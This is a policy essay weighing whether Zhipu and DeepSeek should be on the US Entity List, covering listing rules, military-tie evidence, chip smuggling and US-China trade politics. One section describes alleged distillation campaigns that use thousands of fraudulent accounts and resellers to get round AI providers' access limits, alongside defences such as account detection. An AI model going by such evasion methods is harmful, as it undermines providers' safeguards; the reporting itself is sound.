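# Should Chinese AI model developers such as Zhipu and DeepSeek be on the US Entity List?

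## The Entity List and the January 2025 listing of Zhipu

The Entity List names foreign companies, institutes and individuals to whom nobody may send American goods, software or technology without a licence from the US Commerce Department. The department started the list in 1997 to keep exports out of foreign nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes, and has since used it far more broadly, especially against Chinese technology firms. Since January 2025 the list has included Zhipu, a Beijing company that spun out of Tsinghua University in 2019 and makes the GLM family of large language models, the type of AI system behind chatbots. The US government says it listed Zhipu because the company helps modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputes.

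DeepSeek, the Hangzhou developer whose cheap and capable models alarmed American investors that same month, is not on the list, though US officials accuse it too of helping the Chinese military. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that a government committee had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the Trump administration had held off. On 23 November 2026 the US added seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). DeepSeek was not among them. So as of December 2026 Zhipu is on the list and DeepSeek is not, although they do much the same work and both publish models for anyone to download. Unless a difference between the firms or their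 circumstances justifies this, the US should either add DeepSeek or remove Zhipu.

### How a company gets on the list, and off it

The legal test for listing is in section 744.11 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which govern most commercial exports from the United States. The government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved, is involved, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) already contained this wording a decade before Zhipu's listing, so it was not drafted with AI developers in mind.

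This standard is easy to meet. A company can be listed without having broken any American or Chinese law, and even before it has done anything, because a significant risk is enough. The US Supreme Court also used the phrase about articulable facts in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), to describe the grounds a police officer needs to stop and search someone in the street, which are well below what a conviction requires. The regulation gives examples of conduct that qualifies, such as supporting terrorism or obstructing an American inspection of how a buyer uses exported goods, but these are only illustrations.

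The End-User Review Committee applies the test. The Department of Commerce chairs it, the departments of State, Defense and Energy are members, and the Treasury joins in some cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, sets out the voting rules in *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*. The committee can add a party by majority vote, but it needs a unanimous vote to remove one or change the terms of an entry. The same rules were in force in August 2026, according to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, an online copy of the regulations. In practice, three departments can put a company on the list and any one department can then keep it there, so a mistaken listing of DeepSeek would be much harder to undo than to make.

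A vote to list a company binds exporters only once BIS publishes the decision as a rule, even if no department disputes it. A department that loses the vote can appeal to more senior officials and ultimately to the president. DeepSeek's case has stopped somewhere between the vote and publication.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the Entity List, lets BIS change it without advance notice or public comment. Under BIS regulations, a listed company may afterwards write to the committee's chair to ask for removal or a change to its entry, and a Commerce official conveys the answer. The committee also reviews the whole list once a year, and any member department can propose a change in between, according to BIS. Court is a poor alternative, because the 2018 act also exempts these decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies. Alibaba promised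 in November 2026 to "seek all legal avenues" against the listing of its subsidiary, but this exemption limits its options.

The government sometimes removes entities from the list for reasons other than a changed view of the facts. The rule that listed Zhipu also removed three Indian nuclear institutions. They had apparently applied for removal, since the committee had received information under the procedure for such requests, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) emphasised the benefit of closer energy cooperation with India. In the bureau's *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), Alan Estevez, then the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, said the additions showed that supporting China's military has consequences and the removals showed that there are "incentives for working with the U.S." Because the list reflects foreign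 policy as well as findings about companies, any argument over who belongs on it has to address both.

### What a listing restricts and what it leaves alone

Each entry on the list specifies which items need a licence and how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will treat applications for one. According to BIS, nobody may export those items to the listed party, re-export them from a third country or transfer them within a country without a licence. The requirement applies whenever the listed party has a role in the transaction, even if the items go through an intermediary. Most of the standing exemptions from licensing also do not apply.

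Zhipu's licence requirement covers all items subject to the EAR. These include nearly every commercial item that is in the United States or comes from there, from server processors to office software, and some foreign-made goods produced with enough American content or technology. Exporters could otherwise ship many of these items to a Chinese company without a licence. BIS reviews applications for Zhipu under a presumption of denial, so it refuses them unless there is a strong reason to approve. Some other entries on the list have less strict terms, such as case-by-case review.

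The listing restricts what can be sent to Zhipu. It does not freeze the company's bank accounts or forbid Americans to buy or use its products. An American programmer can download and run a GLM model, or pay Zhipu for access to one, without breaching the Entity List rules. However, a business customer who sends Zhipu unpublished technical data may be exporting technology to a listed party. Research papers and openly published code mostly fall outside the EAR, so Zhipu's engineers can still use American ones.

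Limits on the use of Chinese AI products come from measures other than the Entity List. In October 2026 the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), describing the order as one against Chinese AI companies in general and not mentioning the Entity List. Someone mainly worried about American officials typing secrets into a Chinese chatbot would therefore want an order like this one, because an Entity List listing would not stop officials from using the chatbot.

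People often confuse the Entity List with two other American blacklists. The Treasury's main sanctions list freezes a company's property within US jurisdiction and bars Americans from nearly all dealings with it. The Pentagon's Section 1260H list names firms that the department considers Chinese military companies and mainly shuts them out of its contracts. The department expanded this list in June 2026 (Shi, 2026, *How will the Pentagon's expanded blacklist of Chinese firms affect Xi's US visit?*).

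### The rule of 16 January 2025

BIS announced the Zhipu listing on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The rule appeared in the Federal Register (2025) the next day, at volume 90, page 4617, and took effect at once. Goods already on their way to a port had until 18 February to complete the trip.

The rule added eleven Chinese entries, ten of which are Zhipu and its affiliates: six in Beijing and one each in Hangzhou, Nanjing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Seven have "Zhipu" in their names. Two of the others, Beijing Lingxin and Beijing Yuanyin, have addresses in the same building on Zhongguancun East Road as the parent company. BIS had good reason to name the affiliates individually, because a listing then covered only the legal entities it named, and an unnamed subsidiary could have kept buying. The eleventh entry is an unrelated firm, Beijing Keyi Hongyuan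 Optoelectronics (also known as RSLaser), which works on lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips.

BIS gave its reason for the ten Zhipu entries in one sentence, writing that they advance China's military modernisation through "the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It named no customer, contract, weapon or military unit. BIS gave more detail about RSLaser in the next paragraph, saying that the company was co-developing lithography technology for advanced chip factories in China and that the technology would let China make advanced chips at home for military use. In Zhipu's case, it is hard to tell what "integration" refers to. It could mean building AI into military systems, which would be a serious charge, or combining strands of research, which every AI developer does.

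Some entries on the list carry a numbered footnote that extends the licence requirement to foreign-made goods that would normally fall outside the EAR but were produced with American technology or equipment. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, has had such a footnote since 2020, but the terms BIS set for the Zhipu companies include none. A foreign supplier can therefore still sell Zhipu a product that falls outside the EAR, unless a separate rule restricts the sale, such as the controls on advanced chips for China as a whole.

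News coverage that week often conflated this rule with another that took effect on the same day. The other rule listed Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, after a chip made to its order in Taiwan reportedly turned up inside a Huawei AI processor. Sophgo's case concerned access to restricted manufacturing, and its reasons and terms do not apply to Zhipu.

Zhipu was the first company on the Entity List whose main business was building large language models. It has often been called the first Chinese language-model company on the list, but that is true only in this narrow sense, because companies listed earlier also built such models. In October 2019 Commerce listed 28 Chinese organisations over the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, among them iFlytek, known for speech recognition, and SenseTime, known for face recognition. Both released large language models in 2023,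 while on the list. Huawei, listed since May 2019, has its own models too. Commerce listed iFlytek and SenseTime for the part it said they had played in a surveillance campaign, whereas it listed Zhipu for what BIS described as AI research.

### Zhipu's denial and the public evidence

Zhipu responded that week that it strongly opposed the decision, which it said lacked a factual basis. It added that it had mastered the core technology for every stage of building large models. That claim is about whether Zhipu could withstand the listing and has no bearing on whether the accusation is true.

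The generality of Zhipu's denial reveals little, since Zhipu had no specific allegations to rebut. Alibaba could respond more specifically in November 2026, when Commerce acted against its subsidiary Apex Enterprise Solutions and six other firms. Commerce cited a significant risk that the firms were, or could become, involved in diverting advanced chips to unauthorised users, and Alibaba replied that Apex had "never diverted" such chips. Even then, Stanciuc noted, the specific findings behind the decision were unclear. Such decisions usually come with little public reasoning, so Zhipu's treatment was not unusual in that respect.

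Public evidence about Zhipu mostly concerns its ties to the Chinese state. The company grew out of a laboratory at Tsinghua, a university that does a good deal of defence research. Funds belonging to several Chinese cities have invested in it. OpenAI, a competitor, wrote in June 2025 that Zhipu's leaders met often with Communist Party officials and that the company was selling AI systems to governments abroad. The evidence makes military work plausible but does not establish it, and much of the evidence would apply equally to other large Chinese technology firms that are not on the list.

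Open-weight publication makes the evidence harder to judge. Zhipu has put the trained parameters of many GLM models online, where anyone, including a Chinese army laboratory, can download them without Zhipu knowing. Proof that the military uses GLM would therefore not show that Zhipu had helped it. Stronger evidence would be a contract, a joint project, or Zhipu staff working on a military system. The legal test is loose enough that the committee might count publication itself as a risk, but then almost every Chinese developer of open-weight models would qualify, and some American developers would raise the same concern.

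The committee's file is not public. It may well contain intelligence that would settle the matter, and governments have sound reasons not to reveal how they learn about military procurement. It may also contain little more than the ties just described. Because outsiders cannot tell which, Zhipu's listing is weak evidence that the company did what BIS alleges. The listing is also a poor precedent for DeepSeek, because nobody outside the government knows what standard of proof Zhipu's case met.

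## The case for listing DeepSeek and other labs

The case for putting a Chinese AI developer on the Entity List rests on four claims: that the lab helps China's military or breaks American rules, that American technology helps the lab, that a listing would deny it that technology, and that the resulting harm to the United States would be acceptable. All four have to hold, because there is little point in a listing that deprives the lab of nothing or does the United States too much harm.

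It is fairly clear that American technology helped DeepSeek. The company made its name in January 2025 with R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. R1 builds on an earlier model, V3, which DeepSeek trained on Nvidia's H800, a chip Nvidia designed to stay just within the export limits of the time. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) obtained Nvidia's records and reported that Nvidia engineers had helped DeepSeek train V3 in 2.788 million hours of chip time, less than American developers typically need for such a model. It is harder to show that DeepSeek has done something that warrants a listing.

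### Help for China's military

The most serious accusation comes from a senior State Department official who spoke anonymously to Reuters in June 2025, in a story NDTV published as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*. The official said that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official also said that DeepSeek was passing user information to Beijing's surveillance apparatus, had provided technology services to research institutions of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), and appeared more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and related bodies. Reuters could not verify those records and reported no reply from DeepSeek to the military accusation.

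DeepSeek's models are open-weight, like Zhipu's, so military use of them does not by itself show that the company helped. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA uses models from Meta and OpenAI as well as from DeepSeek and Zhipu, but this does not show that Meta works for the Chinese army. The State Department official said that DeepSeek's support "goes above and beyond open-source access". The 150 mentions are weak evidence for that claim, since a buyer can name a DeepSeek model in a tender without DeepSeek's involvement. Providing technology services to PLA institutions would be direct help, but Reuters reported no contract, date or institution.

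The most detailed public evidence is about indirect use. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of documents on a PLA procurement website from the previous six months in which the PLA explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so this is a tiny share of what the PLA buys. The contracts they describe went to companies other than DeepSeek. One of the biggest winners, Shanxi 100 Trust, sells computing hardware that runs mainly on Huawei processors, and its defence contracts, worth tens of millions of renminbi, are for AI hardware.

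At least one news report has applied this claim to DeepSeek itself. Lokmat Times' *Nine US lawmakers urge War Department to list Chinese tech firms* (2025) cited the Jamestown Foundation as saying that DeepSeek has defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan, but Cheung and Lau give that figure for 100 Trust. Their article does not establish that DeepSeek sells directly to the PLA.

Cheung and Lau found that Chinese military researchers also disagree about how useful the models are. A senior engineer who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters said his team was using DeepSeek, and specialists at the National University of Defense Technology recommend it for electronic warfare. Others complain that R1 is too large to run on small drones and that V3 sometimes proposes over-aggressive targets. The models have some military value, though much of it has yet to be realized.

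John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee, makes a broader argument that does not depend on any contract. He wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in January 2026 that military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between civilian firms and the armed forces, makes it impossible to tell commercial and military entities apart. He added that Chinese law compels all of them to cooperate with state intelligence. This may well be right, but it applies to every Chinese technology company. If nobody can draw the distinction, a list of individual companies is the wrong tool, and controls on the whole country make more sense.

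The End-User Review Committee needs evidence of a risk, not proof, and one verified case of DeepSeek providing services to a PLA institute would probably be enough. The allegations against DeepSeek are more specific than the single sentence BIS published about Zhipu. If the government has the evidence the official described, a listing would very likely meet the legal test. Outsiders have only that unnamed official's word that it does, which is a good reason for BIS to publish more than it did about Zhipu if it lists DeepSeek.

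In Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026), China's foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accused the US of overstretching national security and abusing the Entity List to suppress Chinese companies. His accusation has no bearing on whether DeepSeek works with the PLA.

### Chips and shell companies

The State Department official also said DeepSeek had "large volumes" of Nvidia's H100, a chip under US export restrictions since 2022, and had "sought to use shell companies in Southeast Asia" to evade the controls. The official would not say whether the attempt had worked. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about either matter.

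Three people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s it had acquired after the export ban, though far fewer than the 50,000 that the head of another AI company had claimed. In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud in a case that local media linked to the movement of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia, which has an obvious interest in the matter, said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Both accounts could be true if DeepSeek trained its published models on H800s and kept some H100s for other work.

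Evading export controls is closer to the Entity List's main purpose than anything else in the case against DeepSeek, and an attempt can be enough to meet the legal test. But exporters already needed a licence to send an H100 to anyone in China, and a second requirement naming DeepSeek will do little to deter smugglers who ignore the first. Listing the shell companies and dealers involved might do more, because honest suppliers do not know which companies they are.

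The official also complained that DeepSeek was seeking remote access to American chips in Southeast Asian data centres. In June 2025 such access was generally legal for Chinese companies that were not on a US trade blacklist, so a listing then would have closed a route that DeepSeek was reportedly trying to use. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued a rule to block remote access by Chinese AI firms, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). This argument for a listing is therefore much weaker now.

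### Distillation as a ground for listing

Distillation is the accusation made against the most labs. It means training a model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. OpenAI warned lawmakers the same year that DeepSeek was also targeting its models, according to Malay Mail's *DeepSeek, CXMT among Chinese firms awaiting US Entity List action*. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported a larger alleged campaign of nearly 29 million exchanges through 25,000 fake accounts between April and June.

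The NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the accusation official in a joint advisory in September 2026, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The US agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

The agencies' account of DeepSeek's distillation contains inconsistent dates. They wrote that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which OpenAI and Anthropic released in August and September 2025, well after R1 came out. DeepSeek's updates to R1 and V3 during 2025 may explain part of the mismatch, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was not on the market in mid-2025. The error does not clear DeepSeek, but a committee that has to rely on "specific and articulable facts" would want better dates.

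DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that its base model's training data included AI-generated text from the web. Their denial came before the accusations of 2026 and does not cover later models.

Even if the accusations are accurate, the Entity List may not be the right way to deal with them. Anthropic itself calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, which labs use to make cheaper versions of their own models. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, described the affair as part of a long argument over the line between fraud and industry practice. Breaking a company's terms of service is normally a matter for that company and the courts.

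Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models threaten national security because they are unlikely to keep the original models' safeguards, such as those against helping with bioweapons, and because foreign labs can feed the resulting capabilities into military and surveillance systems. A second argument is that distillation partly offsets the chip controls if it lets a lab save computing power by copying answers. The legal test for listing is broad enough to cover both arguments.

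A listing would not itself stop the copying, though, because it restricts what exporters send, and a lab needs only an account to distill a model. Anthropic already restricts access by region, but the three agencies say Chinese labs get around such limits by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers. The agencies' immediate recommendations are all for American AI companies, which they urge to detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, and share intelligence with one another.

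Zhipu's conduct since its own listing bears this out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity disrupted up to August, names Zhipu among seven Chinese labs the company accuses of distillation since February, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for 20 months when the report came out in September. The three agencies also wrote that by mid-2026 Zhipu had distilled billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

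A supporter of listing could reply that the threat of being listed is what deters distillation. A lab that can still buy American technology might stop distilling to keep that access, whereas Zhipu had already lost that incentive. This is a fair point, and Zhipu's record does not refute it. But the threat works only if a lab believes that stopping will keep it off the list, and DeepSeek would still face other accusations if it stopped. The threat makes more sense for Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun, because distillation is the main public accusation against them.

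### What Congress and the think tanks asked for

After R1 appeared, many people in Washington demanded action against DeepSeek, but their best-known requests were for measures other than an Entity List entry. On 30 January 2025, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the House Select Committee's senior Democrat, wrote to the national security adviser, Mike Waltz, asking him to consider "the potential national security benefits of placing an export control on Nvidia's H20", a chip that was then still legal to sell to China (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Call For Tightening Export Controls on Chips*, 2025). They also wanted limits on federal purchases of Chinese AI and stricter licensing for countries, such as Singapore, through which chips might reach China. To show that chip controls were working, they cited the acknowledgement by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng,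 that the American embargo was a major obstacle.

In the same weeks, Senator Josh Hawley instead proposed a bill to ban all trade in AI technology with China, and Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed one to keep DeepSeek off government devices. In August, seven Republican senators asked Commerce to investigate Chinese models, including any improper access to chips and any breach of American models' terms of use, SC Media reported.

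In December 2025, nine Republicans, including Moolenaar, sent a letter asking the Pentagon to add DeepSeek to the Section 1260H list, not the Entity List. Han noted in *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi* that a 1260H listing brings no immediate bans, though it serves as a warning to American businesses and may push other agencies to act. Exporters could keep supplying a company that appeared only on that list. Lowe, a senior fellow at the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, argues that the government's lists are poorly coordinated, which confuses industry and hampers enforcement.

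In January 2026 Moolenaar wrote to the Commerce Department, which runs the Entity List, asking for guidance to keep the H200, a newer Nvidia chip, away from military users in China and for a rule on Chinese AI models in the United States, but not for a listing. Part of the reason was a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's R1 became up to 50 per cent more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a prompt touched on topics sensitive to the Communist Party. An Entity List entry would not address that problem, because Americans could still use the model.

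Think tanks made similar choices. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) urged the Pentagon to review whether DeepSeek was a Chinese military company, and asked for worldwide chip rules and limits on American investment in Chinese technology. Cheung and Lau called in general terms for norms, safeguards and deterrence. These preferences are reasonable if the worry is Chinese AI as a whole, since a control on the H20 chip affects every Chinese lab, not just the one named in a listing.

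In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Josh Hawley focused on ways around the Entity List. They cited subsidiaries of the chipmaker SMIC, which remained a gap in the controls on semiconductor equipment even though SMIC itself was listed, and Sugon, a listed supercomputer maker that was reportedly acquiring American technology through a front company. DeepSeek would pose the same difficulty. Its founder also controls High-Flyer, the hedge fund that financed DeepSeek and shares computing power with it, so listing DeepSeek alone would not restrict High-Flyer's purchases.

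### Keeping the list current

People who work on export enforcement have made a more direct case for using the Entity List. Philip Luck, who studies supply chains at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, compared it to whack-a-mole in a June 2026 Reuters story carried by the Malay Mail, saying "you've got to keep whacking the moles". New buyers keep appearing, so more American technology probably reaches adversaries if the list isn't updated. When Luck spoke, BIS had added nobody since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade.

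Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce official, said in the same story that "trade policy is overshadowing the use of a critical national security tool". He had been the department's deputy assistant secretary for export enforcement and testified to a Senate subcommittee in that role (Kurland, 2024). BIS has since added firms to the list, including the seven in Southeast Asia in November 2026.

One of Reuters's unnamed sources said that listings matter even more for lesser-known companies, because American suppliers may not know what those companies do. The source was referring to firms that had supplied parts for Russian drones. This is a good argument for updating the list but a weaker one for adding DeepSeek, because any American chip supplier already knows who DeepSeek is and what the State Department has said about it.

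An earlier warning might have made a difference. Moolenaar wrote that when Nvidia's engineers were helping DeepSeek, the company "was not on any U.S. blacklist" and nothing public marked it as a military contractor, so Nvidia gave it the standard support for a commercial partner. Nvidia says it does not support parties on US entity lists, so a listing then would probably have kept DeepSeek from getting that help. But the official's accusations and the procurement notices that Cheung and Lau found all date from after R1 made DeepSeek famous. To catch the next such lab in time, the committee might have to act on little more than the lab's technical promise, but even the loose test for listing requires facts that point to a risk.

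## The case for holding back, and why DeepSeek has not been listed

The Trump administration considered penalties against DeepSeek, and the End-User Review Committee approved listing it, but the Commerce Department did not publish the listing. The administration never announced a decision to spare the company. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the administration was trying not to raise tensions with China, with which it had agreed to a trade truce. Since the Entity List also serves foreign policy, avoiding those tensions could be a good reason to hold back even if every accusation against DeepSeek is true.

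### From proposed penalties to an unpublished listing

The New York Times reported in April 2025, three months after R1 came out, that the administration was considering penalties that would stop DeepSeek from buying American technology. Officials were also debating whether to bar Americans from using its services. An Entity List entry would block the purchases but would not stop Americans from using the services. The administration does not seem to have objected in principle to listing AI developers, because in March BIS had added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that builds large models.

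In 2025 the committee approved listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies. One was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of memory chips, which the Pentagon had already designated a Chinese military company under President Biden. Reuters disclosed the backlog in June 2026, in a story carried by the Malay Mail. One source told Reuters that at least 75 Chinese entities in advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and AI modelling had gone through the committee. Another said officials had identified dozens of companies that sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities, but had not listed them either.

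New listings stopped in October 2025. Several sources told Reuters that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who runs BIS, had tried since late that year to avoid listing Chinese parties for fear of escalating tensions. BIS, which had added nobody to the list for eight months, did not directly answer questions about the gap but said it used many tools, including the Entity List, "on a daily basis".

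The account of Kessler's motives comes entirely from unnamed people. But anyone can check the gap in listings, which began at the same time as the truce.

### What the truce protects

The best argument for restraint, whatever one thinks of DeepSeek, is that China can hurt American manufacturers within weeks by restricting rare earth exports, while listing DeepSeek would at best slow a competitor over a longer period. Rare earths are 17 metals used in the magnets in car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines, and China refines about nine-tenths of the world's supply. In April 2025, during a fight over tariffs, it began to require export licences for seven of them, and in May Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because magnets had run short. New mines and refineries take years to build.

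China has also restricted mineral exports in response to the Entity List specifically. On 2 December 2024 the Biden administration added 140 entities to the list, and the next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and munitions. In late September 2025 BIS extended the list's restrictions to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China announced much broader controls on rare earths, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese material. Its commerce ministry named the BIS rule among the American measures it objected to.

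Publishing the whole backlog would be similar to the December 2024 additions. Listing DeepSeek alone would be a much smaller step, although DeepSeek is better known than almost any other company in the backlog.

The US could also use an unpublished listing as leverage in negotiations with China. The administration has traded AI export controls before. When it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20 chip to China in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described this as part of a deal over rare-earth magnets. American negotiators can leave the DeepSeek listing unpublished for as long as that suits them. Publishing it would use up that leverage, because they could not easily offer to take DeepSeek off the list when any one department on the committee can block a removal.

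However, a threat is of little use in a negotiation unless the other side knows about it, and the public learned of DeepSeek's approval only in June 2026. American officials may have raised it in private. The truce terms that the White House published do not mention DeepSeek.

The Chinese government says the United States should not make such lists at all. When reporters asked about the DeepSeek story, the foreign ministry's Lin Jian urged the US to stop politicising and "weaponizing" trade and technology, according to the Global Times, a state-run newspaper. Hu Qimu, a professor at Huaqiao University, told the paper that the delay, if true, was "a positive signal" at a crucial moment for relations. Hu also said that export controls do little to slow China and that they push its companies to develop their own technology. If he is right, the delay helped China less than his first remark suggests.

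### The affiliates rule

The extension to subsidiaries, known as the affiliates rule or the 50% rule, is the clearest case of the two governments trading Entity List restrictions for minerals. As BIS (2025) described it, any entity that is at least 50 per cent owned by listed entities automatically falls under the same restrictions. Direct and indirect stakes are added together. If one listed company owns 30 per cent of a firm and another owns 20 per cent, nobody may send that firm American technology without a licence, even though the firm itself is not listed.

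Commerce said the rule closed a loophole that let listed companies buy through subsidiaries. Industry objected mostly to the work involved. In Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies*, Thea Kendler, a former assistant secretary of commerce, said exporters would have to do new checks "regardless of whether you're dealing with China". Joseph Hoefer, whose firm lobbies for technology companies, warned that exporters would be busy tracking down ownership records while foreign rivals moved ahead. This burden is real, but it comes from the general rule, and listing DeepSeek alone would impose very little of it.

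The rule would make Zhipu's listing harder to get around, because it would cover any new subsidiary from its first day. It would do less against DeepSeek, because it covers only companies that a listed entity owns, and DeepSeek does not own its sister company, High-Flyer. To cover both, the committee would have to list High-Flyer as well, or list their founder, which would also cover any company he owns at least half of.

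The affiliates rule was in force for six weeks. President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October 2025, and BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November. In exchange, China agreed to suspend the rare-earth controls it had announced on 9 October, according to *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. China kept the licensing system it had set up in April.

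BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) moved the end of the suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless BIS acts again. The rule is a better bargaining chip than a DeepSeek listing because China knows exactly what the rule does and when it returns.

### American measures during the truce

Between June and November 2026, the US government took several other measures against well-known Chinese technology companies. It presumably would have avoided them if a single listing could end the truce.

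On 8 June, a few weeks after Trump and Xi met again in Beijing, the Pentagon enlarged its Section 1260H list of Chinese military companies from 134 entities to 188, Shi reported. The additions included Alibaba, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD, according to *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026), a report in a newspaper that Alibaba owns. The Pentagon also removed ten entities. It may have acted partly because the law requires it to issue this list, whereas nothing forces Commerce to publish an Entity List entry.

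China's foreign ministry called the enlarged list discriminatory, and its commerce ministry demanded that the US reverse it immediately. Alibaba said there was no basis for including it and sued. In late October a federal judge in California ruled in Alibaba's favor on lobbying restrictions, according to *阿里巴巴回应子公司被列入美实体清单* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha). DeepSeek would be much less likely to win a similar challenge to an Entity List entry because judicial review is limited.

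The October measure was more severe, but its targets were much less famous. On October 19th the US imposed sanctions on five Chinese companies over trade secrets taken from Google. *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs sanctions, lists several investment funds linked to Qiji Chuangtan, a start-up investor also known as MiraclePlus. The Treasury blocked the sanctioned entities' property and prohibited all transactions with them except the import of goods.

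China's commerce ministry responded two days later, calling the sanctions malicious and promising "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, Xinhua reported. In the same statement it asked the US to make good use of the two countries' dialogue on AI, which suggests it did not want the dispute to spread. Less than three weeks later, BIS extended the suspension of the affiliates rule, so the US was still keeping its part of the Busan deal.

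Then, on 23 November, Commerce added seven companies to the Entity List itself. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China, though Megaspeed denies this. Nvidia had put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025, according to US authorities cited by the journalist Annabelle Liang (2026) in *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks*. Five of the other six are Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, and related firms in Malaysia and Thailand. The affiliates rule would have extended Swiftdata's listing to every company it owned at least half of, but the rule was suspended, so Commerce had to name them one by one.

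The seventh company is Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. It signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024 and that June paid it up to nearly $474 million in advance, according to Singapore corporate records described by Stanciuc. Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week. A person close to Alibaba said the money was a deposit and that the agreement let Megaspeed rent computing power to Alibaba. That would be ordinary for a data-centre company that wants a guaranteed customer before it buys chips, and it would not require any chip to enter China. The payment shows that Alibaba helped finance Megaspeed's business, but it does not show that chips were diverted.

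Alibaba's reply that Apex never diverted chips does not quite answer the charge. Commerce cited only a risk of diversion and did not state that any had taken place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule. Apex could therefore meet the legal test even if it never diverted any chips. Liang's report the next day included Alibaba's reply but none from the Chinese government.

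All seven companies are in Southeast Asia, and Commerce suspects them of acting as intermediaries between Nvidia and buyers in China. None is a Chinese model developer. Alibaba develops the Qwen models, but Commerce listed its Singapore unit, not the parent company. The remote-access rule BIS had issued a week earlier also dealt with the supply of computing power. In November, then, the administration was prepared to act against the routes by which chips may reach Chinese labs, but it still kept DeepSeek off the list.

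China's reported responses to the June and October measures were protests and warnings. This weakens but does not refute the claim that listing DeepSeek would wreck the truce. A 1260H entry has few immediate effects, the October funds were obscure, and the November companies were outside China. Listing DeepSeek would, at least on paper, cut off a celebrated company in China from American technology, and the Chinese government might feel obliged to do more than protest.

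### Other explanations for the delay

Former officials and analysts such as Kevin Kurland and Philip Luck reply that trade policy has taken priority over a security tool. Their complaint is stronger for the backlog as a whole than for DeepSeek. According to one of Reuters' sources, the unlisted companies include several that supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland in September 2025. If the administration is holding back all Chinese listings to protect the truce, American supplies can keep reaching companies like these, which may well matter more than anything DeepSeek buys.

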